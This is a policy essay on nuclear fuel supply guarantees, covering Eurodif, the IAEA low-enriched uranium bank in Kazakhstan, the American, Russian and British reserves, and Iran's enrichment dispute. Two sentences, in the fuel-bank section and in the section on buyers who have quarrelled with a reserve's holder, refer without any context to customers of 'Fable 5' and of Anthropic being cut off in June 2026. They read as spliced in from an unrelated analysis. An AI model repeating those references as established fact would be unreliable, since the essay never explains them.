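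Iran tried three ways to secure enrichment in the 1970s. In June 1974 it signed two provisional fuel contracts with the AEC, which would lapse unless the two governments concluded a new cooperation agreement. The existing agreement let Iran hold only about six kilograms of American enriched uranium at a time. Iran also discussed buying into a private American enrichment plant, according to the State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, but nobody built it. Third, Iran took an indirect stake of about 10% in Eurodif and lent it $1 billion through the French atomic energy commission.

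After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government halted the reactor programme and stopped its payments. It later changed its mind and asked for its share of the enriched uranium. France refused, arguing that the contract had lapsed, and the two countries disputed the loan until they settled in 1991. Iran got its money back with interest but no uranium. Iranian officials have cited the affair ever since as proof that their country can't rely on foreign enrichment.

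The IAEA expert group describes the same events as a commercial problem. Italy had taken 23% of Eurodif's output, found that it couldn't use that much, and still had to pay for it. Iran, in the group's account, had the same difficulty and received back most of its investment. This supports the French side, since Iran did walk away first, but it doesn't fully answer Iran's complaint. Iran had bought part-ownership of the plant, which looked stronger than a supply contract. But the plant was in France, and the decision about who received the uranium was made there, so when relations soured, Iran's stake gave it only a claim to money.

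### Two negotiations without a guarantee

Governments spent most of the decade after 1977 discussing how to make supply more dependable. The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which ran until 1980, began mainly as an inquiry into the dangers of plutonium. It concluded that no type of fuel cycle carried an inherently lower risk of weapons proliferation than the others. It also concluded that a competitive market was the best assurance of supply, and identified two possible back-ups: a network of suppliers who would stand in for one another, and an international fuel bank.

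The IAEA's Committee on Assurances of Supply took up both ideas in 1980. Seven years later it suspended its work without agreeing on either emergency mechanisms or the principles behind them. The main obstacle was disagreement over what a country must promise to qualify. Suppliers wanted firm commitments against proliferation and were reluctant to give up their right to approve each transfer. Many countries without nuclear power refused any partial deal until the general principles were settled, so the back-up arrangements could not go ahead separately. Countries that wanted to reuse plutonium, partly because they feared interruptions in their uranium supply, also disagreed with those that didn't.

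Meanwhile, the pressure to agree was fading. The 1977–80 evaluation had projected about 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000. Yudin reports that the world had 372 in 2008. Reactor orders had slowed, especially after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and enrichment was plentiful. Buyers who had worried about a shortage in 1974 could now choose between suppliers, which gave them much of the benefit of a guarantee without its conditions.

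### The proposals of 2003 to 2010

The idea came back in 2003, when IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei called for international control of enrichment and reprocessing. Governments expected many new reactors, and a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had been selling centrifuge technology. Yudin counts twelve proposals between September 2005 and June 2007. Three were distant visions of a new world fuel system and one was a list of criteria. The other eight fall into four types, with some overlap:

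| Type | What the buyer would get | Proposed by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market back-up | Fuel from another supplier, or export approval agreed beforehand | World Nuclear Association, six supplier states, Japan, UK | UK assurance took effect in 2011 |
| Virtual reserve | A supplier government's promise to release fuel it holds | Six supplier states, as an option | No shared reserve |
| Physical reserve | Access to a stock set aside for emergencies | US, Russia, Nuclear Threat Initiative | All three went ahead |
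| Multinational plant | A share in output or profits | Russia, Germany | Russian centre only |

The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, proposed in 2006 that if politics stopped one enrichment company from delivering, the others would make up the shortfall in equal parts. But companies can't promise that their governments will issue licences, as 1978 had shown. Six supplier states offered a looser version, promising only to try to allow such exports. Britain went further and proposed that a supplier government consent in advance and let the IAEA decide whether the buyer had met the conditions, which is close to what the German utilities had lacked. Japan proposed an IAEA database of spare capacity to give early warning of supply problems.

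A virtual reserve is cheap because the fuel stays with the supplier and nobody has to build a store. But this arrangement does little to reassure the buyers who wanted the guarantee. The IAEA expert group pointed out that the material would sit in "precisely those countries that are trusted least" by those buyers.

Physical reserves deal with this problem to different degrees. The American stock remained under US control, while Russia agreed to release fuel from its own reserve at the IAEA's request. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million towards a stock that the IAEA would own. Holgate, who presented its offer, wanted the terms of access fixed in advance and applied without political judgement. The offer led to the fuel bank in Kazakhstan.

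Germany's plan for a multinational plant was the boldest of the eight. A host country would cede control of a site to the IAEA, and an international company would enrich uranium there. Yudin expected that a host would be hard to find, and the plant was never built. In 2007, Russia created a company that sells the services of an existing Russian plant at Angarsk, with Kazakhstan as the first foreign shareholder. Partners receive enriched uranium or profits but have no access to the technology. Yudin compares this arrangement to Eurodif. The weakness of both, as Iran discovered with Eurodif, is that the host government still controls the plant.

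Most of the schemes that went ahead were ones that a single supplier government could carry out largely alone or that donors could fund. The collective promises, which needed several suppliers to give up control over their exports together, did not go ahead.

Prospective buyers were lukewarm throughout. Nearly all the proposals came from countries or companies that sold enrichment or hoped to, and South Africa's energy minister warned of "another kind of cartel". The United States proposed the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership in 2006 and initially expected its customers to give up enrichment. It dropped that demand the next year, but by then Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa had shown interest in enriching uranium themselves. Yudin thinks the plan contributed to their interest, because countries feared that the chance to become a supplier would soon disappear.

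The strict entry conditions were another problem. The industry proposal covered only countries that renounced enrichment, and the six-state version required countries to have full safeguards, meet accepted safety standards and not pursue sensitive technology. Yudin observes that a country that met all these conditions could most likely buy uranium on the open market anyway.

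## The IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA keeps 60 steel cylinders of low-enriched uranium in a warehouse in eastern Kazakhstan, a reserve that began with a $50 million offer from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. It is the clearest example of a reserve of last resort. The IAEA owns the uranium, publishes the conditions for releasing it, and will sell only to countries that can't get it any other way. The bank opened in 2019, and there is no sign that anyone has bought from it.

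### Thirteen years from offer to opening

The money came from the investor Warren Buffett, who advised the Initiative. Holgate explained in September 2006 that the offer would lapse unless, within two years, the IAEA approved the reserve and its member states added $100 million in cash or uranium. *IAEA LEU Bank*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative fact sheet, dates the United States' commitment of $49.5 million to the end of 2007. Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the European Union followed in 2008, and Kuwait's $10 million completed the sum in March 2009. The Initiative extended its deadline three times.

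The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved the bank on 3 December 2010, with 28 votes in favour, none against and six abstentions. A year earlier, eight members had voted against a similar reserve in Russia. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* reports several reasons for the change, including American lobbying and the departure of some strong opponents from the Board. The plan's wording probably helped too. Many developing countries suspected that fuel banks were a first step towards taking away their right to enrich uranium, so the plan states that buyers keep that right in full. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were still among those that abstained.

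Only Kazakhstan volunteered to host the bank. Negotiating the host agreement took nearly three and a half years. Rauf, who had coordinated the IAEA's work on fuel guarantees, blames inexperience on both sides and the IAEA's own demands. The two parties signed the agreement in August 2015. Kazakhstan leases the IAEA a storage building at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen for one euro a year. The first uranium arrived in October 2019 and the rest that December. The organisers had had their money for more than ten years by then, so funding explains little of the delay.

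Much of the negotiation was about keeping the uranium out of any single government's control. Zoryana Vovchok, in a legal study that Yudin edited, explains that the host state should treat the uranium much as Austria treats the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. Kazakhstan would guard it but could not search, confiscate or tax it, or restrict its export.

The countries supplying the uranium posed a separate problem. Nuclear material often carries conditions, known as flags, set by the state it came from, and these can include a right to approve every later transfer. A supplier with that right could veto a sale from the bank, leaving the buyer as exposed as the German utilities were in 1978. Some supplier states asked for this right, but the IAEA's staff refused and announced that the agency would buy only uranium free of conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose. It eventually bought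 from Orano of France and Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company. The bank's model sales contract still refers to obligations to the countries of origin. Under the narrow interpretation of these obligations in an internal IAEA note from 2012, any eligible country could still buy, but no supplier has yet had occasion to dispute that interpretation.

### How a request would work

Suppose a country has one power reactor, and its supplier's government has blocked further deliveries. Under the criteria published by the IAEA, a request would go through these steps:

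1. The country shows that exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of low-enriched uranium to the reactor. An ordinary commercial or technical dispute doesn't count.
2. It shows that it can't obtain the uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means.
3. The IAEA checks the country's safeguards record. The country must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. The IAEA's most recent safeguards report must have found no diversion of declared material, and the Board must have no safeguards issue about the country under consideration.
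4. The Director General, who heads the IAEA, decides whether the request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed.
5. The country signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank.
6. The Ulba plant prepares the cylinders, and a train takes them towards a factory that can turn the uranium into fuel.

The plan the IAEA Board approved in 2010 rules out requiring buyers to give up enrichment, although Dalton (2015), in *IAEA Governors Asked To Approve Kazakhstan LEU Bank Agreement*, reported that they would have to refrain from running enrichment plants.

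Opinions differ on how demanding the terms are. Harvey's *From Theory to Reality* describes them as very basic standards of non-proliferation and security, while Rauf considers them stricter than any country's export controls. Each is right about a different stage of the process. Most countries can easily qualify, because nearly every member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty already has the required safeguards agreement, and the bank doesn't insist on the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The restrictions after the sale are tighter. The buyer may use the uranium only at the power plant that lost its supply, unless the IAEA agrees to another site. It also needs the IAEA's consent to enrich the uranium further, transfer it or reprocess the spent fuel. These terms would hardly affect an ordinary power company, but they might matter a good deal to a government that wants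 to keep the option of reprocessing.

### What 90 tonnes can do

The IAEA describes the stock as 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride. Uranium makes up about two-thirds of that compound's weight and fluorine the rest, which gives:

90 × 0.676 ≈ 61 tonnes of uranium

The real figure may be higher than 90 tonnes. The IAEA received 60 full cylinders, and a standard cylinder of that type holds up to 2.28 tonnes of hexafluoride. Together they would hold about 137 tonnes of hexafluoride, containing 92 tonnes of uranium, so the "90 tonnes" may well be the weight of the uranium alone.

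According to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, the IAEA considers the bank's stock enough for one full core of a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, the most common type, or for three reloads. Such a reactor replaces roughly a third of its fuel at a time, so the bank could keep it running for three years if it refuels every year, or about four and a half if it refuels every 18 months.

On a world scale the stock is tiny. Rauf puts the market's output at more than 380 reloads a year, so the bank's share is at most:

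3 ÷ 380 ≈ 0.8%

The bank's stock would fuel the world's reactors for about three days. It can supply one reactor for a few years or three reactors for one refuelling each. If a large supplier cut off a dozen customers at once, most of them would get nothing from the bank, and its published criteria contain no rule for choosing among them.

The bank's founders wanted it to be small. Holgate thought one full reactor core was the smallest stock anyone would find credible, and supporters worried that a large stock would disturb a market that worked well. A US State Department official told Horner that the bank was meant for countries "just starting out" with nuclear power, and that India, for example, had far outgrown it. Focusing on these countries is sensible because a country with one or two reactors has the weakest commercial case for building its own enrichment plant. But the bank therefore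 offers little to countries with large reactor fleets, which could most easily justify building one.

The bank is cheap to maintain. Rauf expected at least $130 million of the $150 million raised to be spent on the uranium, cylinders and delivery. *The Agency’s Financial Statements for 2024* (IAEA, 2025) put the bank's expenses for that year at €0.7 million, which is about as much revenue as the 100-megawatt data centre in the Carnegie model would forgo by standing idle for three hours. The true cost is somewhat higher, because Kazakhstan provides the building almost free and pays some safeguards costs.

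### Holgate's questions about access and price

In 2006 Holgate left the hardest parts of the design to the member states, starting with who would decide whether a country was "in good standing" on non-proliferation. She suggested that the Board, the Director General or a panel of arbitrators could do so. The Board gave the decision to the Director General but required it to follow criteria published in advance. In June 2026, customers of Fable 5 had no such criteria to consult.

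Politics can still affect eligibility, because a country is ineligible while the Board is considering an issue about it. Harvey is right that a majority of the Board could reject a spurious accusation, but a contested one could block a request until the Board dealt with it. Countries with disputed nuclear programmes, such as Iran, are also among those that ordinary suppliers are most likely to refuse. The IAEA has good reason to exclude them, but doing so limits the bank's potential customers to the few countries with clean records that no supplier is willing and able to serve.

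Holgate also expected some governments to want drawing rights approved in advance before they would rely on the bank. The Board has provided only part of this by approving a model supply agreement, so governments know what they would have to sign. The IAEA can't clear a country ten years ahead, because two of the criteria depend on the latest safeguards report and the Board's current business. The bank also doesn't set aside a share for anyone. Someone planning a reactor that may run for 60 years can learn the rules today, but can't be sure that the country will meet them, or that any uranium will be left, when the reactor needs fuel. The IAEA could reduce the uncertainty about eligibility by certifying eligible countries every year, when it completes its safeguards report.

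Holgate suggested charging the buyer the price it had agreed to pay in its broken contract. This would stop a country from staging a dispute with its supplier to get cheaper uranium from the bank. She acknowledged that the bank would lose money whenever market prices had risen. Suppose a reload cost $40 million under the old contract and now costs $60 million. The bank would receive $40 million and could replace only two-thirds of what it had sold, unless donors paid the difference.

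The IAEA chose to make the buyer pay. According to Dalton, the buyer pays the market price at the time of supply, and the proceeds go to replacing the stock. According to the IAEA's current page, the buyer pays the full cost of restocking. The two rules are nearly the same, but the second also protects the bank if prices rise between the sale and the replacement. In the example, the buyer pays $60 million, the bank stays full and nobody has a reason to fake a dispute. However, the bank gives no protection against high prices. In a general shortage, a country would have to pay the shortage price before the cylinders left the plant, and a poor country might struggle to find the money at short notice.

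### From the cylinder to the reactor

A country that passed every test would receive uranium hexafluoride, which a fabricator would still have to turn into fuel assemblies. Holgate thought it unrealistic to store finished assemblies because nobody could know which reactor would need them. Uranium hexafluoride can be made into fuel for many reactors, which makes the bank useful to more countries, but each country has to find a fabricator.

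How much this matters depends on which supplier has stopped. If a country buys enrichment from one company and assemblies from another, and only the first has stopped, it can send the bank's uranium to its usual fabricator. But if one supplier provides both, as Rosatom often does for the reactors it builds, the country may have no one to make the uranium into assemblies, and the reactor may run out of fuel before another fabricator qualifies.

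Holgate proposed licensing alternative fabricators before any crisis, and Yudin argued that a guarantee should cover fabricated fuel as well as enriched uranium. Harvey thought that covering fabrication might also reduce suspicion of the guarantee. Fabrication has little to do with weapons, so guaranteeing it would look less like an attempt to discourage enrichment. The bank would be a much stronger guarantee with a fabrication contract attached. It currently protects buyers against the loss of enrichment services, which are the main concern for governments worried about proliferation but may not be the hardest step for a buyer to replace.

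Transport is the other weak point. Holgate wanted the reserve outside the main fuel-supplying countries, and Kazakhstan, which had no commercial enrichment plant, met that requirement. But it is landlocked. Orano's uranium went by truck to the French coast, by ship to Russia, and then by rail to Oskemen, a journey of more than four weeks. Kazatomprom's share, Kazakh uranium enriched in Russia, also came by rail.

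A four-week wait is tolerable compared with the months that fabrication takes, but permission to cross Russia is a bigger concern. The nearest seaport is St Petersburg, several thousand kilometres away by rail. Under a transit agreement signed in 2015, Rosatom must carry the IAEA's uranium across Russia safely and on time, and Russia may not tax or obstruct it. So if Russia cut off one of Rosatom's customers, Rosatom might have to deliver the replacement uranium.

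Breaking a promise to the IAEA would do Russia more harm than falling out with a single customer, and that may be enough to keep its transit route open. The IAEA also has a transit agreement with China, which offers an alternative. But both deliveries in 2019 depended on Russia, so they did not test the Chinese route, and uranium for a buyer in Europe would have to travel a very long way east before it could go west. Holgate saw some value in having a second host country once the stock had grown. A few cylinders in a country with its own port would probably add more security than the same number at Oskemen.

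### A reserve that nobody has used

In August 2024 the Ulba plant reported that nobody had asked for the uranium since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). The IAEA's accounts support this, since the bank's 2024 revenue was €0.6 million and selling one reload would have brought in tens of millions. In 2026 The Times of Central Asia still gave the stock as 90 tonnes.

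The bank's lack of sales in its first seven years does not show whether it has succeeded or failed. The IAEA's background memo, as Horner quotes it, describes the bank as "designed to be used rarely", and with so few eligible customers and a well-supplied market, it would have made no sales in that time whether it was excellent or useless.

An unused bank could plausibly still do some good. A supplier gains less from threatening a small customer if the customer can get three years of replacement fuel from the bank, so it may never make the threat. The customer may also feel safe enough to keep importing fuel, and neither effect would appear in the bank's sales records.

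But the bank would also go unused if nobody needed it or thought it would help. When Rauf described the market in 2015, the world had more enrichment capacity than it used, and a country with a clean record that lost one supplier could normally turn to another. The bank matters only if all suppliers fail at once, perhaps because of a joint embargo or a war that closes transport routes. Some of those events would also make it hard to get uranium out of Kazakhstan.

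In the meantime, the bank has given Kazakhstan a reputation as a safe place to store nuclear material. Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026) reports that the Kazakh government signalled in May 2026 that it would take Iran's highly enriched uranium if Washington and Tehran reached a deal. Taking the uranium would be a valuable service, but it is unrelated to guaranteeing fuel supplies.

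Better evidence would come from a country that lost its supplier and struggled to find another. If it applied to the bank and received usable fuel in time, other small importers would have a reason to trust the guarantee. If it qualified but didn't apply, that would suggest buyers regard the bank as irrelevant.

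## Fuel reserves held by supplier states

The United States and Russia also keep stocks of low-enriched uranium for countries that lose their usual supplier, and Britain has offered a written promise not to interrupt deliveries. All three have enrichment plants and foreign customers. Their foreign policies could affect supply, so a buyer that relies on one of them has to guess whether the two countries will still be on good terms when it needs the fuel.

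### An American reserve made from surplus weapons uranium

In 2005, Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman announced that the United States would set aside 17.4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium that its weapons programme no longer needed. The Department of Energy began diluting it in 2007 and expected it to yield about 290 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. According to the department's *Notice of Availability* (2011), about 60 tonnes would pay for the processing. The other 230 tonnes would form a reserve, now called the American Assured Fuel Supply. The department estimated that this would provide about six reloads for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, twice what the IAEA bank holds.

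Bodman had offered the uranium to foreign countries with good non-proliferation records. When Congress funded the IAEA bank, however, its appropriators reasoned that the new bank freed up the American stock, and they recommended letting US companies buy from that stock too. The department agreed. This matters to foreign buyers because American demand is large. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) puts the needs of the 96 large US reactors at about 2,000 tonnes a year, so the whole reserve would fuel them for only six weeks.

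Congress changed the reserve's purpose again with the Nuclear Fuel Security Act of 2023. The Act, as set out in the U.S. Code, requires the department to expand the reserve and merge it with a programme meant to support American uranium mines. The department may use only uranium produced and enriched in the United States or, where that isn't practicable, in an allied country. Foreign buyers are still eligible, but the offer Bodman made them has become partly a support scheme for American industry, and they had no contract that would have let them object.

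### Who may draw on it

A foreign power company must buy from the American reserve through a US supplier, which applies for the uranium, buys it and exports it. The application goes to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that also maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The supplier must show that the market can't provide the fuel in time and that the foreign user has good non-proliferation credentials. A committee of officials makes a recommendation and the Energy Secretary decides. For a foreign sale, the State Department must also agree, and the supplier needs an export licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An American utility skips those last two steps and needs only a licence to possess and use the uranium.

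Both kinds of buyer pay a price based on market indices at delivery. Under the 2011 terms, the money goes to the US Treasury, so unlike at the IAEA bank, a sale doesn't automatically restock the reserve.

The terms leave officials a lot of discretion. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Availability* (2013) sets out eight questions for applicants, including whether the country has any unresolved issue with the IAEA over safeguards. Satisfactory answers don't give a country a right to the uranium. The department may rank requests as it sees fit, and it promises only to respond within a reasonable time, taking account of the government's other interests. For some sales, the Secretary must also find that American mining, conversion and enrichment companies won't be harmed. This test is designed to protect the guarantor's own industry, though it should be easy to meet in a real shortage.

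The reserve's location is an advantage for reactors that use Westinghouse fuel. Westinghouse stores the uranium at its site in Columbia, South Carolina, where it also makes fuel assemblies, so the uranium would not have to be shipped elsewhere to be made into fuel.

### The stock since 2022

The department's notices since 2022 mention no sales from the reserve or transfers to other uses. NNSA's *Agency Information Collection Extension* (2024) describes the reserve as still open to applications and allows for ten applicants a year, each spending eight hours on the form. The figure of ten is almost certainly a paperwork estimate, not a count of real requests. The 2023 Act requires the department to "refill" the reserve but also to maintain and expand it, so the word "refill" is weak evidence that any uranium has been removed. Neither the notices nor the Act gives the reserve's current size,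 so 230 tonnes is best treated as the size the department planned in 2011.

The Department of Energy's waiver rules for Russian fuel are better evidence of how strictly it treats the reserve as a last resort. When the United States banned Russian LEU in 2024, a utility could apply for a waiver if it had no "alternative viable source". The department's *Instructions for Requesting a Waiver from the Secretary of Energy* (2024) say that the reserve doesn't count as one, and that a utility need not apply to it first. An American utility could therefore keep importing Russian fuel while the reserve's uranium stayed in South Carolina. This was defensible, because the reserve could have replaced less than six months of the Russian imports allowed in 2024, which were capped at about 477 tonnes.

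### Russia's stock at Angarsk

Russia proposed its own reserve in 2007 and signed an agreement with the IAEA in March 2010 committing 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enriched to between 2% and 4.5%. Russia stores the uranium under IAEA safeguards at Angarsk in Siberia and pays all costs, including security and inspections. The IAEA valued the uranium at roughly $250 million at signing. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA and Russia signed a fuel bank agreement* (2010) reports that the international enrichment centre at Angarsk, a company Russia set up with Kazakhstan, appeared to be managing the reserve.

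Russia has less control over its reserve than the United States has over its own, because Russia holds the fuel but the IAEA decides which countries can receive it. A country that can't buy fuel on the market, for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial, applies to the IAEA. If the country is meeting its non-proliferation obligations, the Director General can contract with Russia for the fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place*. The country pays the current market price, and the money goes towards replacing the fuel.

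### Britain's promise not to interfere

Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance relies on a government promise and involves no stock of fuel. Ministers first proposed it in 2007 as "enrichment bonds". The final version, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), is a model agreement that any supplier government can sign with a buyer's government and the IAEA. Each agreement is attached to a particular commercial enrichment contract. The supplier government issues the export licence once the contract is in force and the IAEA has confirmed that the buyer is eligible. It then promises, "so far as it is able", not to interrupt deliveries.

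This addresses the fear about export licences that drove German utilities away from American fuel in 1979. But the government may suspend the licence if its international obligations or its own published licensing standards require it, and must do so whenever the IAEA can't confirm that the buyer still qualifies. After a suspension, the government may ask for its uranium back, along with any plutonium the buyer's reactor has made from it. The agreement lasts up to three years, which is shorter than the five-year licence Voigt wanted for American exports and a small part of a reactor's working life.

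The four arrangements compare as follows:

| | IAEA bank | American reserve | Angarsk reserve | British assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | IAEA | US government | Russia | No stock |
| Location | Kazakhstan | South Carolina | Siberia | None |
| Announced size | 90 tonnes | 230 tonnes | 120 tonnes | None |
| Who decides | IAEA Director General | US Energy Secretary, with State Department agreement for foreign sales | IAEA Director General, who then contracts with Russia | Supplier government, within the agreed exceptions |
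| Export permission | Kazakhstan may not restrict export | US licence | Russia must let the uranium leave | Licence issued at the start of the contract |
| Main conditions | Clean safeguards record, no other source | Good non-proliferation credentials, no market source, a US supplier | Non-proliferation obligations met, political cut-off | Clean safeguards record, existing contract |

### A buyer who has quarrelled with the holder

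A country with one reactor and a spotless safeguards record might lose its fuel supplier and have to ask for help from a government it has angered, perhaps by closing a military base.

A request for fuel from the US reserve might never be made, because a US company might not want to apply on behalf of a country that is out of favour in Washington. If the company did apply, the State Department could withhold its agreement even if it found no fault with the country's nuclear record. Because there is no deadline for a decision, officials might also be able to block the request without refusing it, by asking for more information until the reactor ran short of fuel.

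A request for the Angarsk uranium would probably get further than one made under the American scheme, because the IAEA would judge the country's eligibility and a quarrel with Moscow isn't a ground for refusal. But Russian staff would still have to release the cylinders, and a Russian train would have to carry them. The IAEA couldn't collect the uranium itself if Russia withheld it. Russia would, however, be openly breaking an agreement with the IAEA, which is a stronger deterrent than anything in the American scheme.

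The weak point of the British assurance is its exceptions. The government could stop deliveries only by citing an international obligation or a published standard, but the model agreement doesn't fix those standards at the date of signing. If Parliament passed a stricter export law, as the US Congress did in 1978, the government could suspend the licence without breaking its promise. The buyer could then only negotiate, unless all the parties agreed to settle the dispute another way.

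Even so, a rule that standards must be published would have helped Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Under a promise like Britain's, the Commerce Department would have had to explain which published standard required it to cut off a hospital in Manchester, even though it could have argued that published regulations gave it the power to send its private letter.

The IAEA bank is the most reliable option in this case because its host country is not allowed to block exports, although a buyer at odds with Russia would still have to worry that Russia could block rail shipments.

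### Angarsk after the invasion of Ukraine

According to the IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre*, Ukraine had joined the enrichment centre at Angarsk, which apparently manages the reserve. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, it is hard to imagine Russia sending fuel to Ukrainian reactors, or Ukraine asking for it.

The war also exposed a weakness in the eligibility rules. The IAEA bank and the British assurance both exclude a country while the IAEA's Board is considering a safeguards issue there. Russian troops have occupied Ukraine's largest nuclear plant since March 2022. If the Board took up a safeguards problem caused by the occupation, Ukraine could, on a strict reading, become ineligible because of Russia's actions.

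For other buyers, Russia's record since 2022 is mixed. It cut off gas to European customers but has been a much steadier supplier of nuclear fuel. GAO reports that Russia met about 20% of American demand for LEU in 2024, while the United States was arming Ukraine. In November of that year, Russia responded to the American import ban by requiring a separate licence for each shipment of enriched uranium to the United States. Russia has thus shown that it will sell to an opponent, but also that it will change export rules in the middle of a contract. The restrictions were unrelated to the Angarsk reserve, which nobody appears to have used, but they affected export licensing, the step at which a release from Angarsk would be most likely to fail.

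The American ban on Russian uranium imports has also made the Angarsk uranium less useful. The ban covers all fresh LEU produced in Russia, and no waiver can last beyond 1 January 2028. After that date, a country that gets its fuel assemblies from an American factory couldn't send Angarsk uranium to that factory, even if Russia released it promptly.

The Angarsk promise has therefore lost nearly all its value for Russia's opponents and their close allies. It still has some value for a country on good terms with Moscow that fears Western suppliers will cut off its fuel. Armenia, another member of the Angarsk centre, could have been such a country for much of the time the reserve has existed. But when a promise works only for the friends of the state holding the reserve, every other buyer has a reason to keep alternatives.

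### Cheaper, larger and quicker

Supplier states can fairly reply that they set up their reserves while others were still negotiating. The Angarsk agreement came into force in January 2011, less than four years after Russia proposed the reserve. The American reserve took about six years from Bodman's announcement to the first call for applications, and the IAEA bank took thirteen to open. The American and Russian stocks also total 350 tonnes, nearly four times the bank's 90.

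Neither stock required a collection among donors. Russia paid for its own, and the United States used uranium it already had. That made the fuel cheap to set aside, though not free, since both governments gave up the chance to sell it. At the price the IAEA put on the Angarsk uranium in 2010, the American stock would have been worth about:

230 ÷ 120 × $250 million ≈ $480 million

It may have been worth more, because it is more highly enriched than most of the Russian material. The British assurance costs almost nothing, and governments could extend it to fuel fabrication, as the proposal suggests.

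The American stock and the Russian one at Angarsk are also more useful together than either is alone, because a country cut off by Russia or by Western suppliers can turn to the other side. Only a country on bad terms with both would be left with the IAEA bank, and such a country might well have a safeguards problem that disqualified it there too. On this view, rivalry between the holders provides much of the protection against political cutoffs that the bank's founders wanted to provide through neutrality.

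This is a good argument for keeping the supplier-held stocks, but it depends on a buyer being able to switch sides in an emergency. Each holder could ask for something its published conditions don't mention, such as a reactor contract or a vote at the United Nations. The IAEA has no reactors to sell and no military bases to protect, so a small country that wants to stay out of the rivalry can ask it for fuel at much less political risk.

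## Whether fuel guarantees have prevented national enrichment

Fourteen countries enrich uranium and nine of them have nuclear weapons, according to a think tank's count in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). About thirty countries run nuclear power stations, so most of them buy enrichment abroad. Fuel guarantees explain little of this, because most of these countries were buying abroad long before Russia and the IAEA agreed on the Angarsk reserve in 2010. The countries that wanted their own enrichment plants are a better test of whether a guarantee can change a government's mind.

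### Five reasons to enrich

Governments that want an enrichment plant usually have some mixture of these motives:

- **Security of supply:** they fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off.
- **Commerce:** they hope to sell enrichment, or to sell reactors with fuel included.
- **Prestige:** they want to master a difficult technology.
- **Legal rights:** they want to use a right they hold under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or at least not to surrender it.
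- **A weapons option:** they want to be able to make bomb material quickly, whether or not they have decided to build a bomb.

A fuel guarantee addresses only a government's fear that its supply will be cut off. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) points out that most supply proposals address only this energy-security argument. Energy security is the most respectable of the five motives for enrichment, so a government with any of the others is likely to cite it. A government's response to an offer of fuel is therefore better evidence of its motive than its ministers' statements.

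### Brazil and Iran

Fear of a fuel shortage probably helped start Brazil's programme. Brazil had bought its first power reactor from the American company Westinghouse and was counting on US fuel when the Atomic Energy Commission stopped taking new orders in 1974. The next year, Brazil signed a deal with West Germany for reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The German enrichment method was disappointing, and Brazil's navy, which wanted a nuclear submarine, secretly developed centrifuges instead. The government announced the navy's success in 1987, and a plant for power-reactor fuel opened in 2006.

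By then Brazil could easily buy enrichment abroad, and it kept importing much of what it needed. A credible guarantee in 1974 might have prevented the German deal, although Brazil's military rulers were also thinking of their rivalry with Argentina. Thirty years later, a guarantee would have offered nothing to the navy or the engineers who had built the centrifuges.

At talks in Geneva in February 2026, the US envoy Steve Witkoff offered Iran free fuel for its research reactors if it gave up enrichment, but Iran turned the offer down. TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt* quotes Witkoff as describing "ten years of no [uranium] enrichment". In The Times of Israel's *US officials say diplomatic path was at dead end* (2026), American officials say the offer tested whether Iran's aims were peaceful and that Iran failed. The United States and Israel attacked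 Iran two days after the meeting.

The refusal is weaker evidence than those officials thought. Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, argues that Iran had little reason to trust the United States as a guarantor. It had left the 2015 nuclear deal while Iran was complying, and had joined Israel's strikes in June 2025 while talks were under way. American fuel would also have required a 123 agreement, the cooperation agreement that US law demands before major nuclear exports, and Congress could have blocked it. Iran still complained about Eurodif, so it was unlikely to overlook this.

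But distrust doesn't explain everything Iran did. It already held 45.5 kilograms of finished fuel for its Tehran research reactor, which uses five to seven kilograms a year. This was a national fuel bank good for seven or eight years, and Iran still wanted to enrich. Before the 2025 strikes it had also accumulated about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far above the 20% the reactor needs. This stock makes sense as a bargaining chip, a weapons option, or both. Davenport notes that the IAEA saw no organised weapons programme and that US intelligence had found no decision to build a bomb, but Iran could still have been keeping the option open.

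Iran's counter-offers suggest that it also cared about the right to enrich uranium. Its proposals included pausing enrichment for some years or limiting it to 1.5%, according to *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026). The 1.5% limit would have let Iran keep its centrifuges running, but uranium enriched to that level can't fuel an ordinary power reactor. Weeks earlier, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had tied enrichment to sovereignty (Reuters, *Iran says right to enrich uranium is key to success*, 2026).

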